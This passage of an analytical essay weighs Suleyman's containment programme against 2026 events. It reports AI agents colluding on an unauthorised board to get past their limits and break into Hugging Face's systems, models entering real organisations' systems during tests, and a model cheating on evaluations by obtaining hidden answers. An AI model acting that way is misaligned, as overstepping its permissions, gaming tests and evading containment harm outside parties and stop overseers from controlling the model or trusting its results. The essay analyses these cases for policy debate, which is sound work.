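The trial provides much less evidence about the professor's claim at that seminar, which concerned someone who could already use a DNA synthesiser. Trained biologists might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can tell good advice from bad and already have the manual skills. The tasks were also proxies for the real ones, and the models tested are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

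To settle the point, researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models, several hundred participants and a group of trained biologists. They would probably have to keep some of the results private, since details of where AI helps most could be useful to people who want to cause harm. A government could run such a trial more easily than a university.

### Whether anyone can contain a system that is not aligned

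Suleyman has said since January 2026 that containment should come before alignment. McCluskey and others doubted whether limits can hold against a system that tries to get around them. In summer 2026, AI agents being tested at two leading companies reached real external computer systems.

The larger case involved OpenAI. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, had probably done it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

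At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Some of the tests dated back to April. In September it reported a fourth incident.

Supporters of containment can argue that these were ordinary engineering failures. The companies had left routes open between their tests and the outside world, which better barriers and closer monitoring would have closed. On this reading, the cases support Suleyman's view that enforceable limits have to come first.

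Safety researchers who worry more about alignment can reply that OpenAI did set limits, and its agents worked together to get past them. The agents were trying to get better results on a test, a kind of motive that researchers had predicted for years and that Suleyman's book discusses only briefly. No criminal had stolen the models, and no employee had ordered the attack. A stronger barrier would have delayed the agents, but they would still have looked for a way through.

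The Anthropic cases fit the first explanation better. If staff tell a model to break into practice computers and accidentally leave real ones within reach, the model may be doing roughly what they asked. It should have noticed and stopped, but the main mistake was in the setup. The OpenAI agents did something nobody had asked for, so the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of misalignment.

Monitoring was the part of containment that failed at OpenAI. The company could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but Hugging Face reported the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

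People who think the danger is overstated also have a fair argument here, because the attacks did limited damage, the companies found the cause within weeks, and they published accounts of it. Societies usually learn to manage technology from small failures like these. McCluskey doubted that failures would stay small for long enough for this to work, and one summer is too short a period to settle the question.

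Misalignment also makes it harder to know what a system can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The model obtained hidden information about the tests and their answers. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. In SemiAnalysis's GDPx, models broke at least one of their rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. Auditors who rely on test scores therefore need a way to tell whether the model cheated to get them.

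Companies could help to settle the dispute by publishing, for each new model, how often it tried to exceed its limits and how often it succeeded. At present outsiders learn about the successes but not how many attempts failed. If attempts became rarer while the barriers stayed the same, alignment training would be the reason. If attempts stayed common but nearly all failed, containment would be working. A rising share of successes despite better barriers would be worrying, because it would suggest that models were advancing faster than people's ability to contain them.

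### The ten steps compared with what exists

Critics called the ten steps naive or unattainable. The table compares each step with what governments, companies and campaigners had done by late November 2026. "Partly" means a real measure is in place but falls well short of what Suleyman asked for.

| Step | What exists | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | More safety work inside companies; small public institutes | Partly |
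| 2. Audits | An Illinois audit law; a voluntary White House accord; evaluators whom companies choose to admit | Partly |
| 3. Choke points | American limits on chip sales to China | Partly |
| 4. Makers | Safety researchers in senior positions at AI companies | Partly |
| 5. Businesses | Companies with a legal duty to consider the public benefit | Partly |
| 6. Government | European powers over general-purpose AI models; no licences | Partly |
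| 7. Alliances | A US–China dialogue and incident channel; no treaty | No |
| 8. Culture | Published accounts of incidents, often with parts removed | Partly |
| 9. Movements | Campaign groups and petitions; no mass movement | No |
| 10. Coherence | No body that makes the other measures fit together | No |

None of the ten measures is fully in place, and there is no good evidence that the book caused any of the seven that exist in part. The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in October 2022, eleven months before publication, and has since loosened some of the limits. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when the book came out, a form of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. OpenAI took the same form in 2025 after a long dispute over its structure. Other people had proposed most of these measures before Suleyman did.

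**Technical safety.** OpenAI reported that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026. The rise sped up after the Hugging Face incident, so the company's own accident seems to have had more effect than any outside advice. The increase was voluntary, and no major government has imposed the 20 per cent safety share that Suleyman proposed, or the duty to share findings, which Gervet records in his notes on the book.

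**Audits.** Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman's argument that safety measures "will struggle to be effective" if nobody can verify them. Illinois now has a law on audits, and on 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. Microsoft, where Suleyman works, was not one of the six companies. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

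METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access a willing company will allow and what it can withhold. The researchers saw private data, interviewed about 15 employees and drew their own conclusions. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones points out that companies grant such access at their own discretion, whereas bank examiners are independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests before METR could publish it.

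METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this finding but, unlike an inspector with legal powers, could not make the company act on it.

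Suleyman's proposals under this step include a check on every order for synthetic DNA. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #196*, in late November, that the United States now has a national policy on screening nucleic acids, which include DNA. Such checks work best when customers order DNA from a company. They would do little about a DNA synthesizer in a garage unless its manufacturer built the check into it.

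**Makers.** Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board is the kind of step Suleyman meant when he told critics to become practitioners. Yet the Hugging Face attack happened at OpenAI even though the company employed many safety researchers. They may have helped it trace and explain the attack, but they did not prevent it.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, test them and fine their makers. No other authority has comparable legal powers over the most advanced models. In the United States, by contrast, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the Trump administration as encouraging companies to police themselves.

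**Alliances.** After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This goes further than many of Suleyman's critics expected, and the incident channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked a system in the other. But neither government has accepted any limit on what it may build.

**Culture.** OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all published accounts of the 2026 incidents. This is much closer to the airlines' habit of reporting failures than anything in 2023. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing success rates on its own research and says Google is starting to follow. He calls Anthropic irresponsible for making METR remove its best evidence. In reply to the same complaint, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how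 to go faster.

McCandlish has a commercial reason to say so, but his argument exposes a real conflict between two of Suleyman's aims, getting researchers to share what they learn and slowing the technology's spread. Publishing facts about an accident usually doesn't help anyone build a better model, but publishing the reasons progress is speeding up often does. An inspector who saw everything and published only conclusions would avoid much of this problem, provided the inspector didn't depend on the company for access.

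**Coherence.** In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Europe and Illinois each have their own binding rules, the US federal government relies on promises, and nobody is responsible for reconciling these approaches.

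The measures in Suleyman's programme that now exist are mostly ones that a single government or company could take alone, and none of those that need rivals to agree or millions of citizens to organise has been put in place. The critics were therefore too harsh about the programme as a whole, but right about the steps needed to contain the technology everywhere, as Suleyman hopes to do.

### The pauses that Suleyman did not recommend

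In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their model training, a form of restraint that is not among Suleyman's ten steps. In August OpenAI said that it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past a network restriction, OpenAI stopped further training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

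These pauses show that companies can stop for a while even in a race, and people who called a pause impossible have to explain that. But the pauses were short, and each company chose when its own began and ended. Zvi noted that by late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Suleyman doubted that an industry-wide pause would last, and his doubt remains untested because no such pause has happened.

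A harder test would come if an auditor or regulator told a company to stop and the company wanted to carry on. The European Commission now has some power to do this, and its first attempt will be better evidence about the sixth step than any number of accords. The equivalent test for the treaty would be a country giving up an AI system it could have built and letting its rival's inspectors confirm that it had done so.
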